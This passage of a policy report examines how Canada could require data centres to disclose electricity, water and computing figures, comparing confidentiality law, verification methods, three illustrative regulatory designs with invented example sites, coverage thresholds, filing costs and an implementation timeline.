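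Section 20 of the Access to Information Act requires officials responding to requests for federal records to withhold a company's trade secrets, as well as commercial or technical information that the company supplied in confidence and has consistently kept confidential. They must also withhold information whose release could harm the company's competitive position. The Supreme Court ruled in 2012, in a case about a drug company's records, that a company claiming competitive harm must show a reasonable expectation of probable harm. Companies don't have to prove harm to protect confidential information, so a data centre operator that has never published its water use would probably argue that the figures are confidential.

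Unless the information is a trade secret, officials may still release it if the public interest in health, safety or the environment clearly outweighs the company's loss. Water use at a site in a drought-prone district would be a good candidate for release. But the company can object and then ask the Federal Court to block the release, so a resident could wait a long time for one site's figure.

The rules for environmental reporting notices favour publication more. An operator that wants confidentiality must request it when it files and give one of the reasons listed in the Canadian Environmental Protection Act. It can claim that the information is a trade secret, that disclosure would probably cause material financial loss or harm its competitive position, or that disclosure would interfere with negotiations. The minister can reject the request if the public interest outweighs the harm to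 the company.

The *Statistics Act* keeps a business's survey answers confidential unless the business consents in writing to their release. Section 18 also prevents courts from using survey answers as evidence, except in prosecutions under the Act. If a data centre's answers showed that it had exceeded its water limit, a regulator could not use them to fine the operator.

| | Access to Information Act | Environmental reporting notice | Statistics Act |
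|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Available on request, with exemptions | The minister can publish | Confidential if it identifies a respondent |
| What the company must do to keep a figure secret | Object when officials propose to release it | Ask when it files, and give a reason | Nothing |
| Can the public interest override secrecy? | Yes, except for trade secrets | Yes | No |

Parliament could avoid most of these disputes by listing in a new Act the figures that officials will publish for each site. An operator could hardly claim to have supplied a figure in confidence if the law already required officials to publish it.

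### When a total reveals one site

A published total can reveal one operator's figures to another. The risk is greatest when one site is much larger than the rest. Suppose a province has three large data centres, the 100 MW example site is the biggest, and the government publishes only the bottom row of this table.

| Site | Electricity per year | Share | PUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 701 GWh | 85% | 1.25 |
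| B | 90 GWh | 11% | 1.50 |
| C | 34 GWh | 4% | 1.60 |
| Published figures | 825 GWh | 100% | 1.29 |

If an outsider looks at the size of the buildings and guesses that site A uses about 85% of the total electricity, their estimate of its consumption will be almost exactly right. Site B's operator can subtract its own 90 GWh from the total and learn that site A uses at most 735 GWh, which is only 5% above the true figure. If one company runs both B and C, it can calculate A's figure exactly. An outsider can also learn a lot about site A from the average PUE, because an average weighted by energy use, like the EU's, depends mostly on the largest site.

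The EU's rules would not prevent this. They allow publication of an average for one type or size of data centre if at least three sites reported, and they set no minimum for national totals. Counting sites isn't enough when one is so much larger than the others. A statistical agency can also test for dominance, for example by withholding any total, including this province's, that would let the second-largest contributor estimate the largest contributor's figure to within 15%.

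Withholding a province's total may not be enough on its own either. If the agency publishes a national total and figures for all the other provinces, anyone can find the missing number by subtraction. The agency would have to withhold a second province's figure or combine several provinces.

The public would then get no separate figures for the provinces where a single site affects the grid most. Publishing yearly figures for each named site would solve this, but a law would have to permit it.

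### Ways to check a report

Few disclosure laws require anyone to verify the reports. New Jersey's law doesn't require audits, and the EU has put off the question until a later review of its label. Under the March draft, national authorities would have from 15 May to 15 August each year to examine the reports before the database issued new labels. They would need a second source of data to detect false figures that look plausible.

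| Source | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity meters | Understated grid use; sites that never filed | On-site generation; how much power reaches the computers |
| Water bills | Understated use of municipal water; summer peaks | Wells, rivers and separate supplies of recycled water |
| Independent audits | Badly placed meters, wrong formulas, missing tenant data | Sites that never filed; records the operator hides |
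| Inspections | Undeclared generators, unmetered pipes, types of chip | Energy and water use before or after the visit |
| Satellite images and permits | Undeclared buildings; cooling and generator capacity | Actual energy and water use; types of chip |

Electricity meters are the best place to start checking reports, because the operator doesn't control the readings. Officials would need legal authority to obtain the readings. They would also need a way to match accounts to buildings, because one site may have several meters or share one with a neighbour.

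Water bills are less complete, but reported water consumption can also be checked against electricity use. Evaporating a litre of water removes about 0.68 kilowatt-hours of heat, and nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat. If the 100 MW example site removed all its heat this way, it would evaporate about 1.03 billion litres a year (701 million kWh ÷ 0.68), or 1.8 litres for every kilowatt-hour its computers used. An operator that reported consuming three litres per kilowatt-hour would probably have included water it returned to the sewer, or made a mistake.

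An auditor can trace a reported figure back to the meter and check that the meter is in the right place. This is the best way to check the reported split of energy between computing and cooling, which utility bills don't show. But the operator usually pays the auditor, and an audit of filed reports can't find an operator that filed nothing. Auditing every small site would also be expensive relative to the electricity involved. A regulator could require audits of the largest sites and a random sample of the others.

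Permits and connection requests are more often public than meter readings, but they are a poor guide to actual electricity use. SOMO's *EU’s data centre expansion will fast-track profits and power* cites a finding by the think tank Leitmotiv that Dutch data centres use only about a third of the grid capacity they have reserved. At that rate, a site with a 100 MW connection would use about 292 GWh a year, compared with 876 GWh if it used the full connection.

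### Finding on-site generation and counting chips

In the earlier example, the 100 MW site generates 200 GWh of its own electricity and buys 501 GWh. If the operator reported only the 501 GWh, the PUE would be 0.89, because the computers alone use 561 GWh. An automatic check would catch this, since a site can't use less energy than its own computers. But if the site generated only 100 GWh and the operator left that out, the reported PUE would be 1.07, which is unusually good but possible, and the operator's figure would match the utility's meter.

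Gas purchases or emissions reports would expose the mistake. Generating 100 GWh at 0.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour would release about 50,000 tonnes, five times the federal reporting threshold. An official who found those emissions in the greenhouse gas data, perhaps reported by a separate firm that owned the turbines, would know that the site had another source of power. For a site with no grid connection, fuel records and satellite images of the turbines may be the only outside evidence.

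The number of chips is harder to check, because a meter reading gives only an upper limit on how many a site can run. On the assumptions used earlier, 80 MW can power about 57,000 H100s, so a claim of 100,000 would be false, but a claim of 30,000 could be true if the site were half empty. Epoch AI's method of studying images of the cooling equipment has the same weakness. It can show roughly how much heat a site can remove but not which chips it uses, and 80 MW of GB200s would have nearly twice the computing speed of 80 MW of H100s.

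To confirm the type and number of chips, officials would need purchase records, suppliers' sales figures or an inspection. Inspectors could check just a sample of the racks. A site with 80 MW of GB200s would have about 615 racks. If the operator had misreported the chips in 5% of them, inspectors who checked 60 racks at random would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one of those racks. The inspection would not show what customers had used the chips for.

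### Signs of bad data

**Missing filers.** Missing reports create a gap between the electricity that utilities sold to data centres and the amount that operators reported buying. Comparing the utilities' customer accounts with the list of reports would show which operators to contact. Missing reports can also make growth look faster than it is, because totals rise when more operators file. The Commission's published totals rose 26% for electricity and 52% for water in 2024, but Stanciuc notes that the data were incomplete. Without figures for individual sites, outsiders can't tell how much of the increase came from new filers. Governments may share the blame for gaps. The Irish Examiner's *Report criticises Ireland's 'struggle to implement necessary systems'* covers a report that criticised Ireland for struggling to set up the systems it needed.

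Estimates tend to be suspiciously regular. An operator may report the same water use every month, or a yearly figure that is always exactly 1.8 times its computing energy because it multiplied by an industry average. Some estimates are reasonable, and the EU's March draft allows well-founded ones where no recognised measurement method exists. The form should ask operators to mark each figure as measured or estimated, so that statisticians don't treat patterns produced by assumptions as real trends.

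Confusion over which equipment belongs to a site can change its reported total a lot. Under the EU's 2024 regulation, an operator measures the fuel going into a cogeneration plant (one that produces both electricity and useful heat) if the plant is inside the site's boundary, and the energy the plant supplies if it is outside.

Suppose the example site gets 200 GWh of its 701 GWh from a plant that turns 40% of its fuel's energy into electricity and sends its heat to nearby homes. If the plant is inside the boundary, the operator has to count 500 GWh of fuel instead of 200 GWh of electricity. This raises the site's total from 701 GWh to 1,001 GWh and its PUE from 1.25 to 1.78, even though the site and the plant run exactly as before.

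Boundary mistakes often show up as a sudden jump in PUE after a sale or an expansion, or as two reports from one address with the same total. Operators could prevent many of these mistakes by filing a simple site plan that marks the boundary and every meter, and updating it whenever either changes.

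## Three ways to write a Canadian rule, with worked examples

Canada could collect data centre figures through a federal survey, provincial rules for grid connections or federal environmental law. The three designs below are illustrations, and no government has proposed any of them in this form. Three invented sites show how the designs differ. The survey would reach the most sites, but the public would learn nothing from it about any individual site. A provincial rule enforced only through grid connections would miss the largest site.

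### The three designs

| | A. Federal survey | B. Common provincial standard | C. Environmental duty and computing report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Statistics Act | Provincial power over electricity | Environmental reporting notice; new Act for computing |
| Threshold | 500 kW of computing equipment | 5 MW of authorised grid demand | 1 MW of computing equipment; clusters of 10¹⁹ FLOP per second; training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP |
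| Who files | Operators; utilities report their sales | The utility's customer at each site | Operators; cluster owners; AI developers |
| Fields | Total and computing energy, on-site generation, water | Forecast and actual demand, total and computing energy, water | Fuel, emissions, electricity, water; cluster location and speed; size, dates and sites of training runs |
| Frequency | Yearly, with monthly figures | Before connection, then yearly | Yearly; before a large training run; within 30 days of a change to a cluster |
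| Access | National and provincial totals | Yearly figures for each named site | Site figures public, subject to confidentiality requests; computing data for officials only |
| Checks | Comparison with utility sales | Utility meters; audits of the largest sites | Fuel and utility records; inspections of a sample of racks |
| Penalty | Prosecution for refusing to answer | Daily fine; no expansion until the operator files | Fines under each Act |

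Ottawa could start the survey soonest, because Statistics Canada can already make a survey mandatory. The form should ask for gross and net water use each month, as Climate XChange suggests. Officials could then calculate water use by either the EU's method or the ISO standard.

The provincial standard would make yearly reports a condition of electricity service. Provinces already have much of what they need to run it. Ontario's Bill 40, as Torys described it in 2025, would have the province's energy regulator set criteria that data centres must meet before they connect. Hydro-Québec's *Nouveau tarif CD applicable aux centres de données* (2026) proposes that data centres authorised for 5 MW or more commit to a ten-year schedule for increasing their demand. A site whose yearly peak fell below 60% of its schedule would pay a charge. Hydro-Québec would therefore have forecast and actual peak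 demand for each large site, and the standard would mainly require it to publish them.

Connection conditions normally bind only new sites, but a province could cover existing ones through the terms of its electricity rates. Hydro-Québec notes that Virginia, Arizona and New York apply their special terms for such users to existing customers too. Projects still awaiting approval are easier to include. *New Brunswick to put proposed data centres through five-point test* (Kervin, 2026) reports that the province's new test covers projects already under review.

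Cutting off a data centre's power over a late form would be disproportionate, so the provincial standard relies on fines. A bill introduced in the US Congress in October would allow fines of up to US$1 million a day for missing or misleading reports (Edwards, 2026, *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water*). That could ruin a small operator within a week, so a Canadian fine should depend on the size of the site. The US bill would also require companies to disclose whether a site's owners had signed non-disclosure agreements with public officials. Provinces could add that question to their form at almost no cost.

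The environmental duty has a weaker legal basis for electricity and water than for fuel and emissions. The computing report would need a new Act. In that report, owners would give their cluster's speed on 16-bit numbers, without sparsity, so that they couldn't choose a precision that kept them below the threshold. ARI wants American reports to separate the electricity used for training from the electricity used to answer requests. A company that rents out chips may not know the split, so a Canadian law should require the chips' users to report it.

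### Three invented sites

The Toronto room is a colocation space on one floor of an office tower. The Montreal site belongs to a cloud company and holds mostly ordinary servers, plus 6 MW of AI accelerators. The Alberta campus trains AI models on GB200 chips, generates all its own power from gas, and has no grid connection.

| | Toronto room | Montreal site | Alberta campus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing equipment it can power | 0.8 MW | 30 MW | 300 MW |
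| Average computing load | 0.4 MW | 18 MW | 240 MW |
| PUE | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| Electricity per year | 5.3 GWh | 189 GWh | 2,628 GWh |
| Water per year | No separate meter | 16 million litres | 105 million litres |
| Direct emissions per year | 17 tonnes | 500 tonnes | 1.3 million tonnes |

The emissions use the same assumptions as the earlier examples.

| Site | Design | Must it file? | What the public learns | What stays hidden |
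|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto room | A | Yes | Ontario's total | The room's own figures |
| Toronto room | B | No | Nothing | Everything |
| Toronto room | C | No | Nothing | Everything |
| Montreal site | A | Yes | Quebec's total | The site's own figures |
| Montreal site | B | Yes | Forecast and actual electricity use; water use | Hourly demand, chips, customers |
| Montreal site | C | Yes, but no computing report | Electricity, water and emissions | Chips, customers |
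| Alberta campus | A | Yes | The national total, and perhaps Alberta's | The campus's own figures |
| Alberta campus | B | No | Nothing | Everything |
| Alberta campus | C | Yes, including the computing report | Electricity, water and emissions | Chips, training runs |

The Toronto operator could fill in most of the survey from its electricity bills. It has no water meter because the tower's central system cools the room, so it would have to mark its water figure as an estimate. Because the room is so small, residents would lose little by not seeing its figures.

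The survey's totals would not reveal the Montreal site's own figures. Data centres in Quebec used roughly 1,370 GWh in 2025, based on Hydro-Québec's figures, and this site would make up about 12% of the provincial total once added. Under the provincial standard, a neighbour could look up the site's water use and check it against the company's forecast. The combined speed of the site's accelerators would fall just below the threshold for a computing report. Its 6 MW could run about 3,300 GB200s, with a combined speed of 8.3 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, and the owner would have to report once the site had about 7.2 MW of GB200s.

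A form that asks the Montreal site about renewable energy would need clear instructions. Quebec's electricity is almost all hydroelectric. But customers who buy it don't automatically get the right to say they use renewable energy, according to a utility notice quoted in Hydro-Québec's *Réponses du Distributeur à la demande de renseignements no 1* (2026). Without instructions, one operator might report 100% renewable energy and another 0% for the same power.

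The Alberta campus poses the biggest problem for the survey. S&P Global counts 22 operating data centres in the province. If they average about 6 MW each, as data centres do nationally, and use the same share of their capacity as the campus, the campus would more than triple Alberta's total data centre electricity use in its first full year. Anyone could then estimate the campus's consumption by comparing that year's total with an earlier one. Statistics Canada might therefore withhold Alberta's figure at the time when the province's power use was changing most.

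The provincial standard wouldn't cover the campus, because the campus has no grid connection. Alberta could fix this by attaching the same duty to the approval of the campus's gas plant. It could also put the duty in the regulations it still has to write under Bill 42, which would cover sites of 10 MW or more whether or not they use the grid.

Under the environmental duty, the campus would publish its electricity and water use along with the emissions it already has to report. If a separate company owned the gas plant, the form would need to name that company so that readers could connect the plant to the campus. In the computing report, the campus would tell officials that it has about 167,000 GB200s, enough to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a week. Keeping that number secret would protect it only partly, since a competitor could work out from the published electricity figure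 that the campus runs the equivalent of at least 133,000 GB200s.

### How many sites each threshold would cover

No official list gives the size of every Canadian data centre, but Hydro-Québec has figures for Quebec. In 2025, its 20 data centre accounts authorised for 5 MW or more used 93% of the electricity consumed by the province's data centres. Hydro-Québec's *A new rate for data centres and a rate adjustment for blockchains* (2026) attributes nearly 190 MW of the sector's 200 MW peak to large sites.

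The estimates below assume that the rest of Canada resembles Quebec, where those 20 accounts equal about 35% of the data centres in the federal count. Applying Quebec's proportions to the 239 sites in the Canada Energy Regulator's *Market Snapshot* (2024) and the estimated 1.4 GW of live capacity gives about 84 sites of 5 MW or more and 155 smaller ones sharing 98 MW. Nobody has published the sizes of most small sites, so the estimates assume that 35 of them have 1 to 5 MW and average 1.6 MW, 40 have 0.5 to 1 MW and average 0.7 MW, and 80 have less than 0.5 MW.

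Hemmadi and colleagues give some actual sizes for the largest sites. OVHcloud's cluster in Beauharnois, Quebec, has 120 MW. Urbacon's six buildings in Richmond Hill will have 148 MW when the last one opens, so the five now running probably have about 123 MW. Stack has 56 MW in three Toronto buildings. The 54 MW expansion in Cambridge makes a fourth large site.

The last two columns add three large projects: Bell's 300 MW site in Saskatchewan and the two Alberta projects that AESO lists as having signed contracts, GLDC Load (970 MW) and the first phase of Keephills (230 MW).

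| Threshold | Filers now | Share of load now | Filers with three new projects | Share of load with three new projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 kW | 159 | 99% | 162 | Over 99% |
| 1 MW | 119 | 97% | 122 | 99% |
| 5 MW | 84 | 93% | 87 | 97% |
| 50 MW | 4 | 25% | 7 | 64% |
| 100 MW | 2 | 17% | 5 | 60% |

These are rough estimates, partly because "MW" doesn't mean the same thing in every source and sites differ in how much of their capacity they use. The count of large sites could also be too low, since some operators don't publish their sizes. Directories probably miss many server rooms that companies run for themselves. According to the Congressional Research Service, very large data centres and colocation sites held 74% of servers in the United States in 2023, which leaves about a quarter elsewhere.

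Even so, the difference between 5 MW and 50 MW is too large to result from the assumptions. A 50 MW threshold would miss about three-quarters of today's load, though it would suit a register of new projects. Below 5 MW, each reduction in the threshold adds many filers but little electricity. Lowering it from 1 MW to 500 kW would add about 40 operators, including the Toronto room's, but only 2% of the load. A short form for these small sites, or a survey of a random sample of them, would give national statistics almost as good as full reporting would.

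The rule also has to define whether its threshold applies to authorised power or actual demand, and whether it counts buildings separately. Hydro-Québec's 20 large accounts together had 662 megavolt-amperes of authorised power (roughly the same number of megawatts) but a peak of only 187 MW. Eight of them were still growing and had an average peak of about 3 MW, so a 5 MW threshold based on actual demand would probably have missed most of them. If the rule counted each building separately, Urbacon and Stack would also drop out of the 50 MW group, leaving two sites with 12% of the load.

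### What filing would cost

The best official estimate of the time needed comes from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), which expects its data centre survey to take 8.7 hours per response, or about US$827 (Voltgrid News). EIA expects its yearly energy survey of manufacturers, which has 60 questions, to take only about 1.9 hours per response (8,484 hours for 4,500 respondents). A data centre form could therefore become cheaper to complete once operators have filled it in a few times.

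| Design | Filers | Hours at 8.7 each | Hours at 1.9 each | Yearly cost at 8.7 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Federal survey | 159 | 1,390 | 300 | US$131,000 |
| B. Provincial standard | 84 | 730 | 160 | US$69,000 |
| C. Environmental duty, without the computing report | 119 | 1,040 | 220 | US$98,000 |

These totals leave out new meters, audits and government staff. Meters would matter most to small operators like the one in Toronto, because installing a water meter could cost them more than years of paperwork.

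The time needed for the computing report is harder to predict. The 2024 American proposal's estimate of 333 hours or more per company is a poor guide because it included describing safety tests and security. Reporting a cluster's location and speed should take closer to the 8.7 hours needed for an energy form.

### Would companies build elsewhere?

European data centre capacity doesn't appear to have fallen since operators began reporting in 2024. The EU had about 12 GW in 2025, and the forecast of 28 GW by 2030 implies growth of about 18% a year. But demand for AI has been rising almost everywhere, and these figures don't show how fast capacity would have grown without the reporting duty. A better test would compare investment in Germany, which enforces reporting fairly strictly, with investment in countries where few operators file. Until someone makes that comparison, the European record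 is good evidence that reporting doesn't make investment collapse, but only weak evidence that it doesn't reduce investment slightly.

Quebec is a tougher test because it is raising data centres' costs by far more than a disclosure form would. Hydro-Québec calculated that its data centre rate would eventually increase an existing customer's bill by 91%, or about $12 million a year for the Montreal site. The utility still expects the sector's peak demand to grow from 200 MW to about 1,000 MW by 2035. That forecast may prove too high, since it is the utility's own and companies are fighting the rate in court. A company that would accept an extra $12 million a year, however, is unlikely to leave over a form that costs about US$827.

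The Alberta campus would cost roughly $6 billion to $10 billion to build and equip, based on the federal innovation department's estimate of $19.5 million to $33.5 million per megawatt, cited by Hemmadi and colleagues. Their article also gives an example of policy that did put companies off, though it concerned whether they could get power at all. Eliot Ahdoot, an executive at the Montreal firm Hypertec, said that Hydro-Québec had "spooked" the industry by refusing permits to cryptocurrency sites in 2018 and announcing in 2022 that it no longer wanted to attract data centres.

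Joe Rowsell, a director of regulatory affairs at Telus, which runs data centres, argued in Policy Options that Canada should require large AI data centres to publish their PUE, water use and carbon intensity. Telus would probably compare well, since Rowsell gives one of its sites a PUE of 1.15, against a world average of 1.56. Operators with worse figures may disagree. Such a rule could deter some investment, but it could also attract some if it helps efficient companies win customers.

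Publishing figures for named sites is the part of the provincial standard most likely to influence where a company builds. If Quebec published them and Ontario didn't, a customer that wanted secrecy could choose Ontario. The standard would therefore work best if the main provinces adopted it together.

### Duplicate forms and outdated figures

If Canada adopted all three designs without coordination, the Montreal site would report much the same electricity figure to Statistics Canada, the environment department and Hydro-Québec. The Alberta campus would report its emissions to both federal and provincial authorities, as it would even without a new rule. Operators have good reason to object to this duplication, but governments can largely prevent it. The environment minister can agree with a province that companies will file only once, and Statistics Canada can collect grid electricity figures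 from utilities. Using the same site number on every form would let officials match the records.

Statistics Canada can use data from the environment department, but it generally can't pass on a site's survey answers for publication. The shared form should therefore go first to the body allowed to publish it.

Fast construction is a better argument against relying on yearly reports alone. Suppose the Alberta campus opens with 50 MW in January 2029 and adds 50 MW every two months. It would reach 300 MW in November, but its average capacity for the year would be only 175 MW. Officials who received the yearly total in June 2030 would have a figure about 40% too low for the campus at its size by then.

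The form could solve most of this by asking for monthly energy use, capacity on 31 December and the capacity expected a year later. Operators could also report any increase of more than 10 MW when it happens. Norway requires operators to report changes within two weeks. The delay matters less for a whole province, because Hydro-Québec's forecast implies growth in peak demand of about 17% a year.

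### The order of steps

The dates below assume that governments start in January 2027.

1. **Agree on definitions, by spring 2027.** Federal and provincial officials would settle what counts as one site, what "MW" means and where operators measure energy and water. This should come first because provinces are still writing their own rules. Alberta has yet to write most of its regulations under Bill 42, and New Brunswick plans to change its law on electricity deals.

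2. **List the sites, during 2027.** Statistics Canada could start with its industry code for computing infrastructure firms, which Hydro-Québec considers consistent with its own definition of a data centre. The code covers firms whose main business is computing, so it would miss a data centre that a bank runs for itself. Utilities' customer accounts could fill many of these gaps.

3. **Ask utilities for a separate data centre line, in the next yearly electricity survey.** This would produce a first national figure for grid electricity before any operator had to file.

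4. **Test the form, in autumn 2027.** EIA planned a second, improved round of voluntary pilots before its mandatory survey. Canada could use its own pilot to test automatic checks for mistakes such as entering watts instead of kilowatts.

5. **Issue the survey and the environmental notice, by December 2027.** Both would cover 2028, with reports due by June 2029. Operators that don't yet measure their water use would know by then exactly what they had to meter.

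6. **Add the provincial conditions, from 2028.** Provinces could publish figures for named sites using the same form. Alberta would have to attach the duty to power plant approvals as well as grid connections.

7. **Pass the new Act, by the end of 2030.** Parliament would need to create the computing report and make the environmental duty permanent, because a notice issued in December 2027 could last only until December 2030. Drafting should start in 2027, since computing thresholds need the most consultation. Until the Act passes, Ottawa could write the same computing questions into its agreements with the AI data centres it funds.
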